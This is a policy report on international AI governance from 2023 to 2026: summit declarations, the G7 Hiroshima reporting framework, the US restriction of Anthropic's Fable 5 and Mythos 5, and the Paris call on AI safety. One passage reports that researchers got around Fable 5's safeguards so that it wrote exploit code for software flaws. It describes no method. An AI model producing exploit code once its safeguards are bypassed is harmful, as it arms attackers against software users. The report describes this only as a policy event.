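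Access for poorer countries is the most persistent subject in the table. It moved from a supporting paragraph at Bletchley Park to the first theme in New Delhi. What these countries can gain depends heavily on their own infrastructure and skills.

### Why the United States, the United Kingdom and China could all endorse New Delhi

Bletchley Park and New Delhi are the only summits whose declarations the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed. China did not sign at Seoul, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign in Paris. The wording of the New Delhi declaration suggests why all three could accept it, although it is not evidence of what their governments discussed in private.

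The New Delhi declaration left out most of the Paris wording that the United States had probably objected to. It does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", and it does not mention gender equality or UN talks on AI governance. Its section on security instead recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", both of which fit the views Vance expressed in his Paris speech.

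The UK's decision to sign is harder to explain, because the New Delhi declaration does little to address the UK's stated objections to the Paris text. It is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. The UK may have signed because the declaration makes much smaller claims. A government that considers a plan for global governance too vague may still endorse a text that barely attempts one. The British government may also have changed its mind about the purpose of declarations, or found it easier to sign once the United States was signing too.

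China had already endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, so its support for the New Delhi declaration needs less explanation. The declaration backs open-source applications, scientific cooperation and cheaper access to AI, and China has long stressed national sovereignty in debates about internet governance. Unlike the leaders' text from Seoul, the declaration contains no call for governments to promote "democratic values".

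The three could therefore support the same text for different reasons, and none had to change a policy. They probably also signed because they wanted good relations with India, the host. Although they all endorsed the declaration, these rivals may still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is or who should control it.

### How many countries signed?

Reports give different totals for Paris and New Delhi, mostly because they count organisations differently or because governments joined later.

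The French presidency's list from the day the Paris summit closed has 58 numbered entries for governments, but Estonia appears twice, so it names only 57. It also names 15 organisations, including UNESCO, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries. It keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. The newswire CNW (2025) carried this version on 12 February.

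For New Delhi, The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the combined total, 88. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

| Summit | Date of count | Total | What the total includes |
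|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 11 February 2025 | 72 | 57 countries and 15 organisations, after removing the second Estonia (French presidency) |
| Paris | As the summit closed | 61 | Described as countries, but matches neither official list (Computer Weekly) |
| Paris | 12 February 2025 | 60 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada) |
| New Delhi | 21 February 2026 | 88 | 86 countries, the EU and IFAD (News On AIR) |
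| New Delhi | 24 February 2026 | 91 | The 88 above, with Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala (IANS) |
| New Delhi | Later official list | 92 | The 91 above, with Colombia (India's Ministry of External Affairs) |

The best figures are therefore 58 countries for Paris and 90 for New Delhi. The "91 countries" in headlines about New Delhi included the two organisations. The Law Gazette's figure for Paris, 60 governments plus the EU and the African Union, probably includes those two twice.

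The signatory counts also need adjusting for EU membership. Only six EU member states signed at Bletchley Park, along with the EU itself, while all 27 signed in Paris and New Delhi. Excluding EU members, the number of countries rose from 22 at Bletchley Park to 31 in Paris and 63 in New Delhi. Paris therefore widened the geographic range of signatories less than the headline figure suggests, and New Delhi widened it much more. Seven countries that signed in Paris, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, are not on the New Delhi list.

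### Did the series abandon safety or widen its agenda?

Some critics thought governments had turned away from safety as early as the Paris summit. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the summit's statement "fails to build on" the safety commitments of earlier summits and contains no tools for holding companies accountable. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, agreed that overregulation was a reasonable worry. But he warned in Shivaram (2025), a report for NPR, that China could take the lead on safety and security if the United States dropped them altogether.

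Others welcomed the change. Writing in *Expert Comment* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called Paris a "welcome shift" away from the earlier emphasis on AI safety, but thought the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, argued that the new institutions and money from Paris, such as the foundation for public-interest AI, mattered far more than the communiqué.

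On severe risks, the declarations support the critics, because governments eventually dropped the subject rather than only adding new ones. In Seoul, ministers added innovation and inclusivity but also wrote the most detailed account of severe risks in the series. The Paris declaration left out the specific dangers and kept only general praise for earlier safety work, and the New Delhi declaration left out the praise as well.

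Governments did not have to drop catastrophic risks from the agenda to attract poorer countries. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park, as did China, and all seven except Brazil signed the more detailed text in Seoul. The United States refused to sign in Paris, after most of the safety language had been removed. The American change of government in January 2025 probably explains more of the shift than any objection from the Global South, but the hosts also had their own priorities, and a shorter list of risks left more room for them.

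The defenders have a better case on the other subjects. Many people will first encounter AI through their jobs, public services or electricity bills, and the early summits covered these only briefly. A government with few computers and unreliable power has good reason to care more about access than about testing frontier models. The fact that 63 endorsers came from outside the EU suggests that New Delhi's themes had wide appeal, although many of them would probably have endorsed such an undemanding text on any subject.

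The declarations also leave out some of what governments said and did about safety. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in New Delhi that countries "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Government institutes kept testing models between summits, and the UK signed its cybersecurity agreement in Paris despite refusing the main statement. Governments therefore kept working on safety, but they stopped using the declarations to say which severe risks they had in common and what they would do about them by a given date.

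When the United States cut off foreign users of two frontier models in June 2026, the New Delhi declaration provided no shared definition of a severe risk and no procedure for consulting the affected countries.

### What Switzerland wants from Geneva

One of Switzerland's two priorities, prosperity for all, continues the agenda of Paris and New Delhi. The other, the safe and responsible use of AI, returns to a subject from the earlier summits that the New Delhi declaration barely covered.

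But "safe and responsible use" could mean protecting patients from faulty medical software, keeping frontier models away from people who want to build weapons, or both. A Geneva declaration could clarify this by returning to the task left unfinished at Seoul. Governments would first have to name the capabilities that make a model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and set a date for agreeing on how to test for them.

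## How does the G7's Hiroshima Process ask companies to report on their AI practices?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, G7 leaders published a list of actions they wanted AI developers to take. Since February 2025, developers have been able to report publicly on how far they follow the list by filling in an OECD questionnaire. Companies choose whether to take part, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true. By late November 2026, 44 organisations had filed at least one report. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI.

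### The principles and the code of 2023

The G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct with the same eleven headings. The principles state the aims, and the code describes what developers should do to meet each one. In December 2023 G7 ministers adopted a version of the principles for "all AI actors", including organisations that only use AI. The code still addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems", although universities, non-profit groups and public bodies may endorse it too.

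The actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* fall into six groups:

- Risk (actions 1 and 2): test models before and after release, with outside testers as well as staff, and fix the problems found.
- Openness and management (3 to 5): publish a report on every significant new model, share information about incidents, and disclose risk management policies.
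- Security (6): protect models against hackers and against the company's own staff, especially the model weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.
- Labelling (7): help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
- Research and public benefit (8 and 9): invest in safety research and in uses of AI for climate, health and education.
- Standards and data (10 and 11): help to write technical standards, and protect personal data and copyright.

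The code lists fairly specific risks to test for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Governments in the summit series did not mention self-copying until the Seoul summit, seven months later.

The G7 was much less specific about how much testing is enough. Developers should make sure their systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not define "unreasonable". Developers also "commit to devote attention" to the listed dangers "as appropriate", which a company could claim to have done after months of expert testing or after one meeting. The code sets no minimum number of tests, no deadline and no test result that should stop a release. It does tell developers not to build or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human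 rights, but each developer decides which risks are substantial.

Some of the code's vagueness was probably deliberate, because the same text had to suit both Google and a small research laboratory, under seven national legal systems and EU law. The G7 also meant the code as a stopgap while governments worked on more lasting rules. Leaders promised to review and update it, but it has changed less than the questionnaire. In June 2026, the handbook for participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), still listed the same eleven actions.

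### From pledge to publication

In the code, G7 governments also promised to develop ways of monitoring it. The OECD helped them to draft a questionnaire and tried it out in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. An organisation that wants to take part goes through five steps:

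1. It checks that it is eligible. It must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments linked to the OECD), or in another country that has accepted the OECD's AI principles.
2. Its staff gather the answers. The OECD estimates that this takes three to four hours, but the early reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, so some probably took far longer.
3. It confirms that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge and submits the form online.
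4. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process).

Some companies announce beforehand that they will take part, but they don't have to.

The questionnaire has seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance, labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The first version had 39 questions, nearly all of them open-ended. An organisation could write as much or as little as it liked, and could answer for a single model or the whole company.

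The OECD does not assess the substance of the answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that the organisation complies with the code. The HAIP logo therefore shows customers that a supplier answered the questions, but not that its models are safe.

Organisations must complete the form at least every 12 months to stay on the list, although the OECD uses the milder word "invited" in its announcements. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses the deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But OECD staff don't verify the answers, so somebody else would have to discover the contradiction. The penalty is removal from an online list. As in the restraint game, a small penalty and a low chance of detection do little to deter cheating. Companies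 may well worry more about consumer law or angry investors.

### What can a reader learn from one report?

Anthropic was among the first developers to file. Of the 39 answers in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 32 only refer readers to other pages on the company's website, mostly its "Transparency Hub". The other seven contain at least some information of their own.

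One question is how the organisation tests whether a model is ready to leave development. Anthropic replied with a single sentence pointing to a section of its hub called "Internal and External Risk Assessments". The report itself does not describe the tests or specify which results would delay a release. The linked page may contain much more, and Anthropic stated elsewhere in the report that it publishes test results with each new model. But Anthropic can rewrite the page at any time, so a reader in December 2026 may not find what was there in April 2025. Anyone who wants to compare the answer with another developer's also has to search two websites with different layouts.

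Another question is whether staff receive training in risk management. Anthropic answered that all staff have security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that new employees learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards its more dangerous models need. This answer is specific enough that an employee could contradict it if it were false. Outsiders still can't check who attended or whether the training affected any decision. They can compare how often two companies train their staff, but annual training might mean a ten-minute video at one and a two-day course at the other.

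### What the OECD and outside researchers found

The OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covers 20 organisations and describes its results as preliminary. Many of the organisations reported increasingly sophisticated testing, including deliberately attacking their own models and using AI to examine other AI systems.

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD summary of the first 19 reports, found that large companies tended to write about risks to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while small ones tended to write about risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to consumers often published documentation on their models, while those that sell to other businesses tended to share it privately with clients. Openness about training data varied widely. Only a few large technology companies had made much progress on tools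 for verifying AI-generated content.

These findings show what companies are willing to report, but they are weaker evidence of what companies do. For example, all participants reported several layers of protection against AI risks, but a company without such protections would have had little reason to volunteer a report.

The most thorough outside assessment comes from two American organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, interviewed people involved and collected 110 survey responses, mostly through professional networks and mailing lists. They considered the framework a significant advance but found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific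 models, and one focused on models. A third relied heavily on links.

Few reports included figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave the least detailed answers, although they had the resources to say more. About half the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, even though they worked in or around AI.

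Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all filed reports, and all three donate to Brookings. One of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the assessment appeared. Brookings says that donors did not influence the findings, and the criticism of large developers is quite direct.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also found wide variation among the reports and attributed this partly to the loose format. Companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so some of the practices they reported may result more from European law than from the G7 code.

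Even CAIDP, which wants binding rules, called the first reports "a meaningful step" towards accountability.

Defenders of the framework mostly value it as a common format. *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), which the business lobby group Business at OECD issued just before the first reports appeared, argued that shared questions would make companies easier to compare and help those that operate under several countries' rules. The first reports largely did not allow such comparisons. Participants also told the OECD that filling in the form had helped them coordinate departments and clarify who was responsible for what. A company could benefit in this way even if nobody outside it read its report, although the evidence for this benefit comes from the participants themselves.

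Critics who want comparable reports also face resistance from companies. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, then consulted a wider group, and met objections to their proposal to score or rank the reports. A ranking would help customers, but weaker companies might decide not to file.

### What changed in May 2026?

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. It kept the seven sections but replaced many open questions with checkboxes, usually followed by a space for explanation. Participants in the first round had asked for something similar. Organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and labels show which questions matter most for each role. According to the OECD (2026), the main aim was to attract more organisations, especially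 small and medium-sized companies.

The new form improves both questions that Anthropic answered in 2025. On testing, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lists methods, including attacks on the model by independent testers, and asks whether government AI safety institutes take part. Organisations must then describe who decides to release a model and what evidence they need. On training, organisations answer yes or no and, if yes, describe their methods. Researchers can now count how many developers use outside testers, which was difficult with the first reports. But a tick beside "independent third-party red teaming" could mean a week of testing by one contractor or months of testing by several teams.

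Version 2.0 also covers topics that hardly came up in 2023. Organisations that build or use agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and act with little supervision, have to list their controls, such as limits on what an agent may do or a way for people to interrupt it. A company with no controls yet can select "Not currently implemented". Another new question is at what point severe risks become "unreasonable", a word that the G7 used in the code and still has not defined. The question refers to the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, and readers can at least compare the companies' own definitions.

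The new version is therefore in some ways more demanding for frontier developers than the old one. But because participation has widened, a growing share of the reports has little to do with frontier models. The newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may interest customers and similar companies, but they reveal almost nothing about whether anyone is testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. A form that all these organisations can use also has to stay fairly general, although the role labels help.

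The OECD adopted some of Bogen and colleagues' suggestions, including a mix of open and closed questions. They also wanted readers to be able to filter reports by company size and role, but the OECD's website still has filters only for keyword, country and reporting period. The OECD still does not verify the answers.

### How many organisations take part?

The headline figures are 19 organisations in April 2025, 25 in early May 2026 and 31 in October 2026. The last figure measures something different from the first two, so the three together do not establish steady growth. The OECD's list of reports shows what each total includes.

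| Date | Reports | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First round, version 1.0 |
| Late May 2025 | 20 | The 19 above, with TELUS Digital |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | The 20 above, with ABEJA, Amazon, Hitachi and Milestone |
| 29 December 2025 to early May 2026 | 25 | The 24 above, with Infosys |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | Version 2.0 only: 16 returning organisations and 15 new ones |
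| Late November 2026 | 35 | The 31 above, with four small newcomers |

The figures of 19 and 25 are running totals for version 1.0. The OECD restarted the count for version 2.0, which had reports from 31 organisations by October. Of these, 16 had also filed under version 1.0 and 15 were new. The other nine organisations from version 1.0 had not filed again, so 40 organisations had filed at least once. The figure of 31 is the better guide to how many still take part. The questions also changed between versions, so the 16 returning organisations' answers are not fully comparable with their earlier ones.

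The OECD calls all 25 reports the "first round" on its website and says its 2025 analysis covered them, but the analysis used 20.

The national figures have a similar problem. Seven Japanese companies filed in the first round and seven under version 2.0 by October, but the total under version 1.0 had risen to nine by the end of 2025, and SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had not filed again. France went from none to nine, probably in part because it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. No organisation listed under the United Kingdom or Italy has filed, although Italy's presidency oversaw the framework's development.

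Pledges are an even less reliable measure. When version 2.0 was launched, 57 organisations had promised to use it, by the Japanese ministry's count. Only about 20 of those on the OECD's list had filed by late November. Amazon had not filed a new report, and Mistral AI, the leading French model developer, had never filed one. Both may still file, because the pledges had no deadline. Anthropic filed without appearing on the pledge list.

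Only six of the 16 companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit have filed a report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI have neither filed one nor pledged to. The eligibility rules appear to exclude developers based in China, so the framework would not cover some of the world's most capable open models even if every eligible company joined.

### What does the Friends Group do?

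Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to win support for the G7's approach from governments outside the G7. By August 2026 the group had 69 member countries and the EU, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Members don't have to pass a law or persuade any company to report. The 31 reports published in October came from organisations in only nine countries.

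A parallel Partners' Community of companies and other organisations supports the governments' work. It grew from 16 founding members in February 2025 to 52 by October 2026. Joining it does not require a company to file a report either, and IBM, for example, is a member but has never filed one.

The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026 and agreed on a plan of voluntary activities for the following year. *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists workshops on how to use the reporting framework, seminars on managing AI, and a study of how the framework fits with national rules. Singapore's media and technology regulator is working on the study with the Japanese ministry and a private school in South Korea that has reported under the framework.

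These activities may help companies that would like to report but don't know how. But in January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations were ineligible or possibly ineligible to report, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Thailand's foreign ministry nevertheless helps organise the workshops on the framework.

Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every member country. They also suggested that governments in the group consider the reports when buying AI systems or funding projects. Officials would then have a reason to read the answers closely, and a company that gave a false answer could lose a contract as well as its place on the OECD's list.

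## How has the G7 responded to the most capable AI models in 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days before G7 leaders met at Évian, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline worldwide. The G7 had no procedure for this. Its reporting framework relies on annual requests for information from companies, so it is little help when a model is withdrawn suddenly. Over the next four months, leaders and ministers discussed access, testing and financial risks, but mostly agreed only to continue their discussions. Governments made firmer promises in the Paris call of 9 November, but it is not a G7 text, and the United States had not signed it as of 10 November.

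### What did the US government order?

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Only Fable 5 went on general release, with much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations, including some in health care, power and water, in "more than 15 countries", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

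The order was legally a licence requirement, though news reports variously described it as a ban on foreigners and as a shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not US citizens or lawful residents. Until Lutnick granted a licence, it was in effect a ban for everyone it covered. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

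Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders had only its evidence because, as Just Security noted at the time, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons.

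The legal basis was uncertain too. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied the requirement to citizens of every foreign country, including the other six G7 members. He also treated access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this, because a user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

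The controls lasted 18 days.

| Date | Decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access | Nobody, because Anthropic suspends both |
| 26 June | The department exempts named partners from the licence for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
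| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Fable 5: the public worldwide; Mythos 5: approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The US government kept some influence over access after 30 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with officials on when foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had also set up a voluntary system in which the government previews the most powerful models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so allies cannot tell in advance which models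 the system will cover.

### What did leaders agree at Évian?

Both models were still offline when the summit opened on 15 June. On the last day, G7 leaders and their guests had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives. The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* (2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the leaders of Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

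Every G7 country had at least one company at the lunch. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. That is plausible, especially as several of them were already spending heavily on their own AI capacity, but a host might also invite a company from each country out of politeness.

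Leaders agreed on only one paragraph about frontier models, in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They gave officials three tasks:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs. They should involve financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies.
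- The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, should share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with other institutions through existing G7 groups.

None of these tasks has a deadline. Leaders did not mention the US order, access to models or testing before release. In a passage on energy and other commodities, they called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but did not apply this principle to AI.

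At his closing press conference, Emmanuel Macron described a larger agreement. He told reporters that leaders had agreed to build a "platform" on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about security (transcript in Macron, 2026, *G7*). Ministers were to finalise it in September. He wanted to keep powerful models away from authoritarian governments and attackers without democracies cutting one another off.

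No joint text from Évian records this agreement. Leaders may well have reached it, but outsiders have only the host's account, and hosts have reason to describe their summits favorably. Bitter also quotes leaders as agreeing to "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. He doesn't name the statement he is quoting, and the paragraph on frontier models contains neither promise.

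### What became of the "trusted partners" scheme?

The leaders' most practical discussion at Évian was about a way around the US restrictions. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that a limited number of "trusted partners" might get access to American frontier models, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) added that the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to improve their cyber defences. The EU had been seeking access to Mythos to study its implications. At the lunch, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that European access to the best models was also in America's interest because their financial systems were interconnected.

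Nine days after the summit, Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5 in a letter that restored access for "trusted partners" listed in an annex. Anthropic described these organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The letter also let their foreign employees use the model, but it did little for the hospitals and power companies abroad that had used Mythos before. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, so the G7's scheme no longer had a ban to exempt anyone from.

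The scheme does not appear to have become a formal G7 arrangement. In October, G7 ministers did not list it among their existing channels for coordination, and the Paris call does not mention access to American models. Individual governments may have negotiated access privately with Anthropic and the US government, but such deals would not be a common set of rules that every ally can read.

### Canada's proposal and the finance ministers' exercises

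In September, Canada proposed an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. AI minister Evan Solomon said on 22 September that he had discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts that day. He had also raised AI safety with members of the G20, a larger group of economies that includes China and India. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

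Carney's comparison to the Financial Stability Board doesn't quite fit what Solomon described. The G20 created that board in 2009 to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It makes recommendations and reviews how its members follow them, but national authorities inspect individual banks. An AI board that evaluated unreleased models itself would need developers to hand them over, and the US government would have to at least tolerate this. A board more like the Financial Stability Board could instead set common methods and check whether national institutes use them. It would be much easier to create, but it would not provide testing for countries without their own institute.

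The G7's finance officials planned a more modest response, a set of tabletop exercises on AI risks. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the plan on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In such an exercise, officials work through an invented crisis and decide at each stage whom to call and what to do. Officials are concerned that AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. Because many banks rely on the same few technology suppliers, one attack could reach several banks before anyone repairs the flaw.

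The Cyber Expert Group had simulated a large cyberattack across G7 countries on 18 May, before the Évian summit, so the new exercises respond to the leaders' request but also build on earlier work. When Katayama announced the exercises, officials had not set a date for them.

### What did ministers decide on 20 October?

The G7's most detailed text on frontier models this autumn was the chair's statement from an online meeting of its digital and technology ministers on 20 October, which France chaired. All G7 members, including the United States, took part, as did the EU and the OECD. 春夏冬, the editor of a Japanese news site, described the statement using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

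The ministers were concerned about cybersecurity, about models behaving in unintended ways that could lead to loss of control, and about deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before a model's release. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents. This is much more specific than the paragraph from Évian.

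It is still a chair's statement, which means that France published it as its own account of the discussion and the United States and the other members did not have to endorse every sentence. In one passage, the French presidency alone recognised the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". Twenty days later, the signatories of the Paris call adopted almost the same sentence in their own names. Some G7 governments may have been unwilling to say it jointly in October, though French drafters may simply have reused the sentence.

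Ministers also considered ways to improve coordination, and one option was a dedicated high-level group. They did not decide to create it. The reason for considering one is that responsibility for AI security is now divided among four G7 groups:

- a digital and technology working group;
- a cybersecurity working group made up of national agencies;
- the Cyber Expert Group, which reports to finance officials under the French presidency;
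- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which reports to foreign ministries.

In an emergency like the one in June, all four could have a claim to act and none would be in charge of the others. A high-level group could bring them together quickly. For the technical work, ministers preferred to use what already exists, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, standards organisations and the international network of government testing institutes. This avoids a long argument over who would run a new body, but it means relying on a reporting framework whose answers nobody verifies.

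### What does the Paris call promise?

On 9 November, Macron brought together around 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers in Paris and online (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, 2026). They discussed public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings of serious incidents and accountability for developers. A joint text published that evening, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), has a part on each of these topics. The table compares its main promises with their limits.

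| Subject | Promise | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Publish findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings, with no start date |
| Safety standards | Ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous standards | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluators | "Where appropriate" and consistent with existing arrangements |
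| Shutdown | Developers build ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | No promise to pass such a law |
| Incidents | Recognise the value of common categories and timely warnings | Will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
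| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure, confidential channels | Covers concerns about systemic risks raised on reasonable grounds |

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful. It covers unreleased models, so it applies during the dangerous period when a developer is training a powerful system or using it internally. An outside evaluator could ask a company to demonstrate the mechanism. The mechanism cannot work on copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded. Developers acknowledged the related risk that someone may remove such a model's safeguards, but they did not promise a specific remedy.

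The Paris call also returns to dangers that governments had left out of the New Delhi declaration, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its signatories did not define when a risk becomes intolerable, which ministers had hoped to do after Seoul. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth. The criticism is fair for most of the promises, since there is no deadline or inspector and the signatories did not agree to report on their progress.

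### Who signed it?

The Paris call is not a G7 text, although France held the G7 presidency at the time. Its first six government signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, of which only Canada and France belong to the G7. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists these signatories, and the declaration was still open to new endorsements when the list was published.

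The list of signatories changed within a day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments, including four of the seven G7 countries. It omits Sakana AI without explanation, leaving nine companies. The text also differs slightly, as the French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the areas in which signatories want quick results and the Canadian copy does not.

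On 10 November, the list of signatories still did not include the United States, Germany, Italy or the EU. China and India were missing too. The call was open to further signatures, so a government's absence that day does not mean it had refused to sign. Of the nine companies that The AI Track listed at Évian, only Google had not signed the original version.

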